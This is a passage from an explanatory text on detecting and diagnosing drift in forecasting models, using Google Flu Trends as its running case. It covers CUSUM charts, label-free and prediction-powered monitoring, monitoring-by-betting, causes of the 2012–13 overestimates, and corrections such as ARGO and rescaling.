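A second total, with the signs reversed, covers underestimates. In this made-up example, a shift begins in week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, y | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| y − 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
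| Total, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

No single error is alarming, since the largest is 2.1 standard deviations, but the total passes 5 in week 10. The total was last at zero in week 4, which gives a rough date for the break. The size of the shift is approximately k plus the total divided by the number of weeks since then, or 0.5 + 5.1/6 = 1.35 standard deviations.

Choosing h involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detection. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of observations before an alarm for this chart and for a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever one value is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

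| True shift, in standard deviations | Simple rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly data, the CUSUM chart would give a false alarm about once in nine years and detect a shift of one standard deviation in about ten weeks. Lowering h to 4 would shorten that delay to 8.4 weeks, but false alarms would be nearly three times as frequent, at about one every 168 weeks. After a repair, when a second fault is more likely, the forecaster can start the total at h/2 instead of zero. According to the same chapter, this cuts the delay from 10.4 observations to 6.35 and shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 observations to 430.

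The simple rule is enough to catch errors as large as GFT's worst. In the week of 30 December 2012, GFT was about four percentage points too high, when its average error until then had been 0.30. The rule would have caught that as soon as the CDC's figure came out. The CUSUM chart is more useful for a smaller, lasting bias like that of 2011–12.

The averages in the table assume independent errors. If the errors are autocorrelated, large ones tend to cluster, and the total passes h far more often by chance. A common remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and chart only the remainder, but this also removes part of any real shift. With an autocorrelation of 0.6, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.4 in the remainder, which has a standard deviation of 0.8. The shift is therefore half a standard deviation on the new chart, and the average delay in detecting it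 grows from about 10 weeks to nearly 38, longer than most flu seasons.

### What the inputs alone can reveal

These methods need a reference figure for every period. Waiting for ten observations is tolerable if the CDC publishes one a week, but not if each figure takes five years to arrive, as happened with Germany's vaccination coverage. Because the usage signal arrives every day, forecasters may look for the break there instead.

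Machine-learning researchers call the correct answer for a single case a *label*. In flu surveillance, a label might record whether a particular searcher was ill. *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting drift, notes that labels may come too late or never, and that without them a detector can only track the distribution of the inputs. The following example shows what such a detector misses. Suppose a log records the age group of 1,000 people who searched for flu symptoms. A model estimates how many of them are ill using the rates that held when the forecaster fitted it, which were 60% for younger searchers and 40% for older ones.

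| | Younger searchers | Older searchers | Actually ill | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was fitted | 500 (60% ill) | 500 (40% ill) | 500 | 500 |
| New mix of searchers | 200 (60% ill) | 800 (40% ill) | 440 | 440 |
| New relation to illness | 500 (30% ill) | 500 (20% ill) | 250 | 500 |

A test on the log would raise an alarm under the new mix, even though the estimate is still right. It would not detect the new relation, which leaves the log unchanged but makes the estimate twice the true number.

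*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticises existing methods of detecting drift without labels for reacting to any change in the data, even if it doesn't affect the model's accuracy. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that these methods rely on the inputs and the relation changing together, so they miss a changed relation when the inputs stay the same. The 2017 paper proposes tracking the relation indirectly, without labels. That can work when a change in the relation also affects the inputs, as a news scare often would, but not in the case in the last row of the table, where the inputs are unaffected.

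A forecaster can detect the change by asking a small random sample of searchers whether they are ill. Out of 50 searchers, about 25 would say yes if the old relation still held, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, but only 12 or 13 would under the new one.

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes saving labels by requesting them only to check alarms raised by a first test. This reduces false alarms, which the paper considers the main drawback of detectors that don't use labels. But if the first test uses only the inputs, a change that doesn't affect them won't trigger a request for labels. Some labels therefore have to come from regular random samples, even when the first test raises no alarm.

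### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Two methods published in 2026 make better use of a small amount of reference data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks a deployed model's *risk*, its average error on a scale from 0 to 1, by combining a few true labels with many that another AI model produces.

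Suppose the deployed model classifies searchers as ill or well. An AI checker reviews 1,500 of its decisions and judges 12% of them wrong. Interviewers find out whether the searcher was actually ill for another 100 decisions, chosen at random, and 16% of those turn out to be wrong. The AI checker judged only 11% of the same 100 wrong, so it seems to miss about five percentage points of error. The combined estimate of the model's error rate is 12% + (16% − 11%) = 17%.

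This can be more precise than the interviewers' 16% alone. If the 100 cases happened to be unusually easy, both the interviewers' figure and the checker's figure for them would be low, and part of that bad luck cancels in the subtraction. The general formula multiplies both of the checker's figures by a weight η:

estimated risk = η × (checker's error rate, unlabelled cases) + (true error rate, labelled cases) − η × (checker's error rate, labelled cases)

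The weight η controls how much the checker influences the estimate, and at η = 0 it has no influence. The method sets η from earlier rounds, so a poor checker gets less weight. A poor checker makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

The monitor averages the estimates from all rounds so far and calculates a lower bound on the true average. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the sum of a user-chosen tolerance and an upper bound on the model's original risk. If the true average never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs and however often someone checks it. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 25% in most experiments, which is rather permissive.

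In each round of their tests, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without.

| Test | Round in which average error passed the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasingly noisy images | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Language model, harder questions from round 200 | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

A competing method that used no new labels never raised an alarm in the image test, even though the inputs were visibly changing. In the language-model test, the alarm came at round 509 on average with the weakest checker and at round 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The checkers shorten the delay, but most of it remains.

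Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole past. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 rounds and then rises to 20%. If the monitor tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the running average takes another 1,000 rounds to reach that limit. The longer a model has worked well, the more slowly the monitor reacts when it fails. Restarting the average periodically would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

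The guarantee holds however the data shift and however good or bad the checker is. But it requires at least one true label in every round, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must be drawn at random from the same population. It doesn't hold if the labels come only from people who complain, or if the forecaster uses labels from last month's cases to correct this week's. The cases used to measure the original risk must also represent normal conditions. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is sound.

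### Monitoring by betting

A risk monitor needs a definition of error, but someone watching a stream of text or images may not know in advance what kind of change to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates what it measures as data arrive. Normally that would invalidate any limit on false alarms, because someone who keeps trying new measures will eventually find one that seems to have changed. The method avoids this by fixing the measure before each new observation arrives, just as a gambler places a bet before seeing the outcome.

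Before each observation, the monitor uses the past stream to choose a score between 0 and 1 that it expects to be higher if something has changed. The score might be the probability that a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The return *r* on the bet is the new observation's score minus the average score of a calibration set, which is a sample collected before any change. The monitor's wealth M then becomes

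M = (1 + previous M) × (1 + 0.5·r)

With a wealth of 10, a calibration average of 0.5 and a new score of 0.9, the return is 0.4 and the wealth rises to 11 × 1.2 = 13.2. A score of 0.3 would have reduced it to 11 × 0.9 = 9.9. The 11 includes a new stake of 1, added every round in case the change is only now beginning.

If nothing has changed, the returns average zero and the expected wealth equals the number of stakes added so far. With an alarm threshold of 300, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 300 observations. If a change makes the returns average 0.2, the wealth grows by about 10% a round on top of the stakes and passes 300 after roughly 36 observations. This guarantee allows occasional false alarms if the monitor runs long enough, whereas prediction-powered monitoring limits the probability of *ever* raising one.

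Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. In simulations, a set of 30 was enough. False alarms came too early only with a set of 10 and a target of 10,000 observations between false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest version used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and soon selected the question of whether a review mentioned atmosphere. It beat a fixed monitor for which the researchers had written a description of the right topic in advance. On bird photographs in which the share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, the fastest version combined such questions with a numerical representation of the images.

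Monitors that chose their own measures were also tested on real notes from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts notes that doctors then edit. They detected a software update faster than monitors with fixed measures did. One measure that the language model proposed was the share of drafts containing unnecessary non-clinical material, which fell from 93% to 60%. The doctors also reported that the notes had improved, so the monitor had correctly detected a change that did no harm.

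The method looks for any change in the data it receives. If it received only the search log from the earlier example, it would miss the new relation between searches and illness, as other tests without labels do. The hospital data included the doctors' corrections, which served as a kind of label. A flu forecaster could get a similar benefit by asking a sample of searchers whether they were ill and giving the method each person's query and answer.

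The guarantee also assumes that, before any change, the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Flu searches in January don't resemble those in July, so a monitor calibrated in summer would raise an alarm every winter. The calibration set has to be separate from the stream, and the monitor must not use it to choose the scores. If a language model does the scoring, it also has to stay the same, because a provider that replaces it with a new version without notice could set off an alarm when nothing in the stream has changed.

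Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, expects independence to fail in conversations with AI models as well, because users adapt to earlier answers and each exchange affects the next. Xie also notes that guarantees calibrated on the old data may no longer hold after an alarm. A flu forecaster would then have to withdraw both the estimate and its published margin of error, at least until they had refitted the model and measured its errors again.

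## Finding out why the signal changed

A cumulative-sum chart can show roughly when a forecast began to fail, but the right repair depends on the cause. If Google's engineers were wrong to blame news coverage for the overestimates of 2012–13, their proposed correction for heavy coverage would not stop the real cause from distorting forecasts in weeks with little coverage. Lazer and colleagues also warned that the correction would weaken the signal in a winter with both severe flu and heavy coverage.

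Lazer's team blamed changes to Google Search, while Olson's team suspected changes in how people searched and epidemics unlike those in the data used to fit the model. Each explanation implies something different about when and where the errors should have appeared.

### News coverage

Copeland and colleagues proposed that worried people had reacted to the news by searching for flu, as readers had done on a small scale after the 2008 *New York Times* story. Their chart shows a spike in flu news in the winter of 2012–13.

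The timing within the season supports them. Between the week of 23 December and the week of 13 January, the CDC's figure fell by a quarter while GFT's estimate rose by a third. There was plenty of alarming news in those weeks. Olson and colleagues cite *New York Times* reports from mid-January that New York had declared a public health emergency and that pharmacies were under pressure to meet demand for vaccine. A lasting change to the search engine would not by itself make searches climb while illness declined.

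But GFT's estimates had been too high since August 2011, long before the 2012–13 news coverage, and were about 65% too high in the first week of 2012. Lazer and colleagues also point out that the engineers' chart supposedly starts in 2004, but its news data seem to begin only in 2010 and so omit the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009. They doubt that coverage was heavier in 2012–13 than in those two scares, when the 2009 model performed relatively well.

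That comparison is weaker than it looks because the engineers fitted the 2009 model to data from September 2003 to September 2009. They chose its queries partly because those queries matched the clinic figures during the bird flu scare and the first wave of swine flu. Only the autumn of 2009 shows how the finished model performed during a scare, and its estimates were then somewhat too low. The subject of the news may also matter. A curious reader in 2005 would have searched for "bird flu", which was probably not in the model, whereas people who read about a bad winter for ordinary flu search for terms like "flu symptoms".

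*The impact of social and physical distancing measures on COVID-19 activity* describes a search-based monitor that Lampos and others developed in 2020 and that England used for COVID-19. Its series is weighted to reduce the effect of searches made out of public interest. This shows that the risk of such searches distorting the signal is credible, but it isn't evidence about what happened to GFT.

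### Changes to Google Search

In 2014 Lazer's team argued that Google's changes to its own search engine were a more likely cause than news coverage. They used the term *blue team* dynamics for cases where a service provider changes its product for business reasons and so alters the data the product generates. They used *red team* dynamics for cases where the people being studied deliberately manipulate the data, and saw no sign of this in Google Flu Trends. Healthy people who search for flu after watching the news fit neither term, because they are not changing the service or trying to distort the count.

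Lazer's team singled out two changes. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches on some results pages. In February 2012 it began to show people who searched for symptoms a list of possibly related conditions, a change announced in *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (Zeiger, 2012). Someone who typed "fever and cough" might now see "flu" in the list and click on it, starting another search. This could matter a good deal because GFT counted exact strings, and everyone who clicks on the same suggestion adds to the count for a single string, while people who type their own words spread their searches over many.

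The team also had some evidence from Google Correlate, a public tool that found the searches whose frequency over time best matched a given data series. They compared the searches that matched GFT's estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed GFT's errors. The new features could plausibly have prompted these searches. The timing also roughly fits, since the first change came two months before the long run of overestimates.

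Google's own posts give this account limited support. Provine (2011), in *Organizing lists of related searches*, described the June change. A search for Greek philosophers would now bring up links to Plato and Aristotle, a search for van Gogh would list his paintings, and a search for a film would list its cast. None of the examples involves illness. Lazer's team wrote that the feature recommended flu treatments to people who looked up flu, but the post they cited for the change doesn't mention this.

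Suggested searches also predate 2011. In *Fresher related search suggestions*, Mukherjee and Westall (2008) wrote that Google already offered them often. The data behind the 2009 model therefore included some searches prompted by suggestions, so suggestions could have pushed the estimates up only if their effect later grew. It probably did, because the first item in Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012), a list of 40 changes for February 2012, is wider coverage of related searches. But this change and the list of conditions both came about six months after the run of overestimates began. They may have added to the errors of 2012–13, but they can't explain the 65% error in the first week of 2012.

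The coincidence of dates in June 2011 is also weak evidence. According to *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011), Google made roughly 500 improvements to search in a typical year, or nearly ten a week, so anyone who looks for a change shortly before a forecast went wrong is almost certain to find one.

The matching searches are more informative, but they fit the news explanation about equally well. A person with a cold who has just read about a terrible flu season may well search for how to tell a cold from flu, with or without a prompt from Google. The matches may also be overfitted, because Google Correlate picked the best ones from a huge number of searches and had only national data for this comparison.

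Regional data allow a better test of whether a redesign changed the signal. A redesign that raised flu searches across the country should have raised GFT's estimates everywhere, but Shaman's team found that in autumn 2012 the estimates agreed with the CDC's figures in five of the ten US regions. A redesign could explain this pattern only if it affected some regions much more than others, or had little effect until people were worried.

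### An unfamiliar epidemic

Olson and colleagues suggest that both versions of GFT performed poorly partly because later epidemics differed in season, regional spread and patients' ages from those used to fit the models. All three can affect how a query relates to doctor visits. For example, young adults may use different search terms from older people, and a parent may search for a sick child. GFT's data did not include patients' ages, so the model could not adjust for them.

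This explains the failure of spring 2009 well. The epidemic came out of season, mainly affected younger people and hit some cities far harder than others. Searches about flu complications, on which the old model relied heavily, also did not keep pace with doctor visits.

The type of epidemic explains the 2012–13 error less well, because that winter had a close precedent. Influenza A/H3N2 was the main virus in both 2003–04 and 2012–13. Both epidemics began early, peaked in the last week of December and were about equally severe according to traditional surveillance. The data for the 2009 model included 2003–04. The model put that season's national peak in the right week, but it put the 2012–13 peak three weeks late and far too high. If only the type of epidemic mattered, the model should have handled both winters about equally well.

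News coverage was heavy in 2003–04 as well, so the comparison also counts against the simplest version of the engineers' account. Something about how people searched, or how the news reached them, had probably changed in the nine years between. (The model had the advantage of having been fitted to the earlier winter, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks.)

Olson and colleagues suspect that the media changed both searches and visits to the doctor in 2012–13, so the clinic figures may have been at fault. But the gap was just as large when they compared GFT's estimates for New York City with records from the city's emergency departments, so an error confined to the CDC's network is unlikely.

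A different illness can also inflate the count. In the model that Lampos's team rebuilt, searches for another winter virus, RSV, supplied about a quarter of the signal in 2011–12. Some of that season's overestimate may therefore have come from people who were ill with something other than flu, or whose children were.

### What the evidence can't settle

Two causes fit the record better than one. A lasting cause seems to have raised the estimates from 2011, and a temporary one raised them much further around the New Year of 2013. News coverage is the best candidate for the temporary cause. The lasting one could have been a redesign, a gradual change in people's habits or a poor choice of queries.

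A rough calculation shows how the lasting and temporary causes might have combined. GFT's estimate was 1.30 times the CDC's figure in the week of 23 December 2012 and 2.34 times the CDC's figure three weeks later. If the lasting cause produced all of the December error and its proportional effect stayed the same, the temporary cause must have multiplied the January estimate by a further 2.34/1.30 = 1.8. The true split could be quite different, since news coverage was already increasing in December.

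In the engineers' experiment, retraining the model removed about 40% of the error in the worst week. One would expect a partial improvement like this if some of the problem was already present in earlier data and some was new. But retraining may also have improved the model in ways unrelated to either cause.

Outsiders can't go much further, because Google never released the full list of queries or its measure of news coverage. They can't check whether the model used queries that the new features suggested, or whether news coverage also rose in the weeks of 2011–12 when the estimates were too high. The few example queries that Google published don't help, because Lazer's team found that they were not strongly related to either GFT's estimates or the CDC's figures.

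Google was in a much better position to find out. If its logs recorded whether a person had typed a search or clicked on a suggestion, the engineers could have counted the two separately. They could also have withheld a new feature from a random group of users and compared how often users with and without it searched for flu. Neither method would have shown which searchers were ill.

### Asking the searchers

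Some of the same researchers, including Lazer, later set out to measure that directly. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, linked people's searches to their answers in a health survey. They used a market research company's panel of about 20,000 Americans who had agreed, for payment, to install software that recorded their browsing.

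The researchers invited 1,180 panel members who had searched for flu-related words or visited flu-related pages in the winter of 2014–15, and 4,000 who had not, to take a survey. They matched the groups on total number of searches, because someone who searches a lot is more likely to use a flu-related word by chance. 654 people answered, a response rate of 13%. The survey asked which symptoms they, their children and other adults in the household had experienced since November. The researchers counted fever with cough as influenza-like illness, and by that definition 35% of respondents reported a case in their household.

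Trained coders then sorted the searches and page visits by hand, using the rules in *Supporting Information* (Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues, 2020). They counted "Fever and cough 5 days" as a search about an illness and "1918 flu" as one prompted by news or research. They discarded "Saturday night fever soundtrack" and "cat cough". Two coders agreed on 89% of the searches.

People in households with flu-like symptoms were 1.57 times as likely to make an illness-type search as people in households without them (95% interval 1.05 to 2.34). Symptoms generally had no such effect on news-type searches. This is direct evidence that illness leads to searching, which GFT's designers had only assumed. But the ratio is small. If 35% of households were ill at some point and searched at 1.57 times the rate of the rest, households without illness would still make 54% of the illness-type searches (0.65/(0.65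 + 0.35 × 1.57)), even after people had removed the news-related searches by hand.

The ratio is probably higher during a week of illness, because the study compared behaviour over a whole winter. A family that had flu for one week in January counts as an ill household from November onwards.

Search habits differed widely between groups. Fathers were almost nine times as likely to make an illness-type search when their children had symptoms as when they didn't, though the interval around that estimate runs from about 2 to 42. Mothers searched often whether or not their children were ill. People who used search engines heavily also made more flu searches when they weren't ill. The signal could therefore shift if the mix of these groups changed. Differences by race and education were not significant.

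A third of respondents had looked up their symptoms online without consulting a health provider, while only 6% had consulted a provider without going online. An increase in searches by ill people may therefore not show up in the reference data, the CDC's figures.

The study has some weaknesses. People had to remember symptoms from months earlier, and they may have searched on a phone or computer that the software didn't track. The questionnaire was also confusing, because it asked about "the last three months, since November 1, 2014" but went out in late March and late April. Someone who took "three months" literally would have left out an illness in December, when flu peaked that season. The researchers found no difference between early and late respondents in how often they reported symptoms, which is somewhat reassuring.

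They then built a forecast from Bing searches, weighted to match the population of each area. One week ahead, its mean absolute error was 0.157 percentage points, compared with 0.175 for a similar model that used only past CDC figures. Two weeks ahead, the errors were 0.263 and 0.299. The forecast was also more accurate than the CDC-only model in all four places where they tested it locally: Delaware, New Mexico, New York and Washington, DC.

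A survey from 2014–15 can't show why GFT failed two years earlier. To diagnose a break, a forecaster needs the same survey from before and after it, which would show whether the ill or the healthy had changed their behaviour. Both surveys would need larger samples than that of Wojcik and colleagues. With intervals as wide as theirs, the ratios from the two surveys would have to differ by a factor of nearly 1.8 before a forecaster could be confident of a real change. Four times as many respondents would reduce that factor to about 1.3.

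### A diagnostic procedure

The forecaster should check the reference data first, because every other test depends on them, and then date the break separately for each region and each query. A break that appears everywhere on one day suggests a different cause from one that spreads over a season. Before looking at the detailed data, it helps to write down the pattern each suspected cause would produce, since almost any pattern can seem to fit a favourite explanation afterwards. More than one cause may be at work, so the forecaster should keep checking the others after finding support for one.

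| Suspected cause | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the reference data | A second, separate source agrees with the forecast | The second source agrees with the official figure |
| News coverage | Errors rise and fall with an independent count of news stories, and healthy people report searching more | Errors begin before the coverage or continue long after it ends |
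| Redesign by the platform | The extra searches come from clicks on a new feature, and only among users who have it | Users without the feature show the same increase |
| Changed user population | Each age group searches as before, but the mix of groups has changed, and reweighting removes the error | The error remains after reweighting |
| New habits among the ill | In repeated surveys, ill people search more or less often than before, or use different words | Ill people search as they did when the forecaster fitted the model |
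| Unfamiliar epidemic | The errors are concentrated in age groups, regions or months that had little flu in the fitting data | The model gave the right level for a similar past epidemic but not for this one |
| Another illness | Laboratory tests show another virus spreading, and searches specific to it account for the excess | Other viruses are at normal levels, or the error remains without those searches |
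| Deliberate manipulation | The excess comes from a few accounts or automated searches, at a time when someone stands to gain | The excess is spread across ordinary users and nobody benefits |

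## Repairing the forecast with recent reference data

Google kept secret the search queries that Google Flu Trends (GFT) used, so outside researchers couldn't rebuild the model. Several groups instead corrected GFT's estimates with the CDC's latest figures. This can reduce any error that persists from week to week, even if nobody knows the cause.

### Adding CDC figures and GFT's recent errors

Lazer and colleagues put GFT's estimate into a regression with four other kinds of information:

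ILI(t) = α + β₁·GFT(t) + β₂·ILI(t−2) + β₃·[GFT(t−2) − ILI(t−2)] + β₄·[GFT(t−3) − ILI(t−3)] + γ(week of the year)

- GFT(t) is GFT's estimate for the current week.
- ILI(t−2) is the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier, which the researchers took to be the newest one available.
- The two differences in square brackets are GFT's errors two and three weeks earlier. If GFT has been running too high, negative values of β₃ and β₄ lower the new estimate.
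- γ is a separate adjustment for each week of the year. It allows for regular effects such as Christmas, when people put off routine appointments and ILI makes up a larger share of the remaining visits.

A simplified version of the model shows what the error terms do. If β₁ is 1, β₃ is −1 and every other coefficient is zero, the model subtracts GFT's error from two weeks earlier. For the week of 13 January 2013, GFT's estimate was 10.56% and its latest known error was 8.62 − 4.65 = 3.97 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.59%, compared with a CDC figure of 4.52%. A week later the corrected estimate is 3.63%, compared with 4.22%. Because the correction is two weeks old, it is too small while the error is growing and too large once the error shrinks.

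Lazer and colleagues first tested the combined model on data from before Google's 2013 revision. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.232 percentage points, less than half of the 0.486 for Google Flu Trends (GFT). Over the first 30 weeks after the revision, they found an MAE of 0.085 for the combined model, 0.211 for GFT and 0.233 for a model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year.

The national improvement in 2013–14 was not statistically significant (p < 0.20), because 30 weeks is a short test. The improvement across the ten US regions was significant (p < 0.001), but the regions shared one winter, so their errors were probably related and the true significance is weaker. The paper also doesn't describe which weeks the researchers used to fit the coefficients. This matters because a model with 52 seasonal terms could fit 30 weeks closely without predicting well.

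Kandula and Shaman later corrected GFT with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were GFT's current estimate and the previous three weeks of GFT and CDC figures. For weeks in the current season, they used the CDC's provisional figures, as a forecaster would have had to. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The error for that season was still about 1.15, well above the 0.431 from CDC data alone.

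### Reweighting the search terms every week

All these corrections treat GFT's estimate as a single number. If one query has gone wrong, they can only adjust the total. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, went back to individual search terms, which they got from Google's public tools. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". Its equation is

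y(t) = μ + α₁·y(t−1) + … + α₅₂·y(t−52) + β₁·X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀·X₁₀₀(t) + ε

Here y is the logit of the CDC's ILI figure and each X is the logarithm of one term's search frequency. The model therefore uses a year of past flu levels and the current week's searches for 100 terms. Each week, the forecaster does the following.

1. Take the most recent 104 weeks for which the CDC has published a figure.
2. Choose the coefficients that minimise the squared errors over those weeks plus a penalty, λ·(Σ|αⱼ| + Σ|βᵢ|).
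3. Put the newest CDC figures and the current week's searches into the fitted equation to get the estimate.
4. When the next CDC figure arrives, add that week to the data, drop the oldest one and start again.

Without the penalty, step 2 would have no unique answer, because the equation has 153 coefficients and only 104 weeks of data to estimate them from. The penalty also removes weak terms. It grows in proportion to a coefficient's absolute size, so a term stays in only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients instead, which adds almost nothing when a coefficient is near zero, so few terms disappear completely.

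On average, the weekly fit kept 14 of the 100 search terms. The researchers chose the first list of terms by correlation with ILI, and it included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", which the fit often gave a weight of zero.

Yang and colleagues tested the model retrospectively on the period from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it only the CDC figures from before each estimate. They reported errors relative to the error from repeating the previous week's figure. The table converts these to MAEs in percentage points.

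| Period | Repeat last week's figure | Last three CDC figures | Last three CDC figures and GFT | GFT | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2011–12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 2012–13 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.21 |
| 2014–15 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Adding Google Flu Trends (GFT) estimates to a model based on the last three CDC figures improved its estimates during the 2009 pandemic but worsened them in 2011–12, even though the researchers refitted that model every week, as they did ARGO. ARGO did better than all the other models in each ordinary flu season. Some of its advantage may come from using 52 weeks of past flu levels, since the rival models used only three.

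The searches seem to have helped most with changes in direction. The correlation between weekly changes in the estimate and in ILI was 0.76 for ARGO and 0.39 for the model with three past figures.

ARGO still made errors when GFT had failed. In the first week of the 2009 outbreak its estimate was too low, because the weight it gave to past figures kept it close to the normal level for the time of year. The next refit gave more weight to the searches and less to the past figures. In 2012–13 its estimated peak came a week late. The researchers expect any abrupt change to Google's search engine to cause similar errors until the model has adjusted.

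This was a retrospective test by people who knew how the seasons had turned out. Such tests often look too good because they use revised data, but using the CDC's figures as first published hardly changed the results.

ARGO has had several successors. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) combined national and regional searches and reported that, over nine years, their errors were 30% lower than those of the best alternative they tested. The state-level version in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) reduced errors by 28% on average. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* introduced a version that accounts for links between related search terms.

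Much of this evidence comes from ARGO's developers. In separate work, *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (Morris, 2024) also combined searches with past ILI data. Over the four seasons from 2015–16 to 2018–19, Morris's best network had an MAE 10.3% lower than the leading existing model's, and it gave an uncertainty range with each forecast.

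### During and after COVID-19

Ma, Ning and Yang (2022), in *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information*, tested ARGO on US ILI figures from July 2020 to October 2021. Nationally, it still beat both a forecast that repeated last week's figure and a model that used three past figures. Adding COVID-19 case counts as an input lowered its MAE by a further 11%.

State estimates lost more accuracy. The state version of ARGO had a root mean squared error of 0.260 percentage points, only 5% lower than the 0.273 from repeating the previous week's figure. Ma and colleagues then built a second model that also used COVID-19 cases and data from neighbouring states. For each state, they switched to whichever model had been more accurate over the previous 15 weeks, which reduced the error to 0.205.

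These results show how well the models predicted influenza-like illness (ILI), which Ma and colleagues say may have been "contaminated" by COVID-19 cases. Refitting a model makes it match its reference data again, so it also reproduces any new flaws in those data.

The CDC's annual flu forecasting contest changed its target in 2021 from influenza-like illness to hospital admissions for flu. US hospitals did not have to report these until February 2022, so the new series was short. Djorno and colleagues used older surveillance data to extend it back to 2012, then tested their cleaned Google Trends data on October 2022 to April 2024.

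They refitted their model every week on the latest 104 weeks, much as ARGO does, but adding the raw search data still raised the squared error by 54% nationally. Frequent refitting can change the weight on a search term, but it can't recover information from a series that is mostly zeros. The 58% gain from the cleaned data is also in squared error, and means the typical error fell by about 35%. Most of the gain came from combining similar search terms. Over 80 weeks of national forecasts, the improvement was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The evidence across the states was much stronger.

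### Rescaling GFT's estimate

A much simpler repair keeps GFT's percentage change from week to week and discards its level. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, used this formula:

estimate(t) = ILI(t−1) × [1 + c × (GFT(t) − GFT(t−1)) / GFT(t−1)]

If GFT is always double the true figure, the doubling cancels because both GFT estimates are double. The constant c allows for GFT also exaggerating changes. The best value of c for 2010–13 was 0.65, so ILI rose by about 6.5% when GFT rose by 10%.

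In the week of 13 January 2013, GFT rose from 10.11% to 10.56%, an increase of 4.5%. The CDC's figure for the week before was 4.33%, so the formula gives 4.33 × (1 + 0.65 × 0.045) = 4.46%. The CDC's figure for the week was 4.52%.

| October 2010 to July 2013 | Within 10% of the CDC's figure, in 29 weeks of high flu activity | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| GFT | 2 weeks | 177.4 |
| Repeat last week's provisional figure | 12 weeks | 17.0 |
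| Rescaled GFT | 17 weeks | 12.1 |

Most of the improvement over GFT comes from using last week's CDC figure. Adding GFT's changes reduces the squared error by another 29%. A forecaster can apply the formula about a week before the CDC publishes its own figure.

Martin and colleagues got c = 0.66 from the data for 2010–12 alone, so the formula could have prevented most of the 2012–13 error. They describe c as stable, but that claim is weaker after Google revised GFT in 2013, because the best value for the following season was 1.1. Regional values had also ranged from 0.35 to 1.0 in the earlier period. With the old value of 0.65, the formula still improved on GFT in 2013–14, perhaps because most of the improvement comes from last week's CDC figure.

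Their largest error came in the week after Christmas 2012, and part of it may be due to the CDC's figure, which measures ILI as a share of doctor visits. That share peaked in the last full week of December, when fewer people were seeing a doctor for other reasons. The number of ILI visits peaked two weeks later, in the week of 6 January, and GFT's estimate peaked one week after that. GFT's timing was therefore less wrong than a comparison with the CDC's percentage suggests.

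### Damping news-driven spikes

Google proposed reducing the influence of certain queries during heavy news coverage. Lazer and colleagues objected that this could also weaken a real signal. This risk is common because journalists report on flu most when many people have it.

The running example shows the trade-off. Suppose 2% of people are normally ill at this time of year, and the forecaster halves any excess over that level when coverage is heavy.

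| During heavy news coverage | True share ill | Undamped estimate | Damped estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
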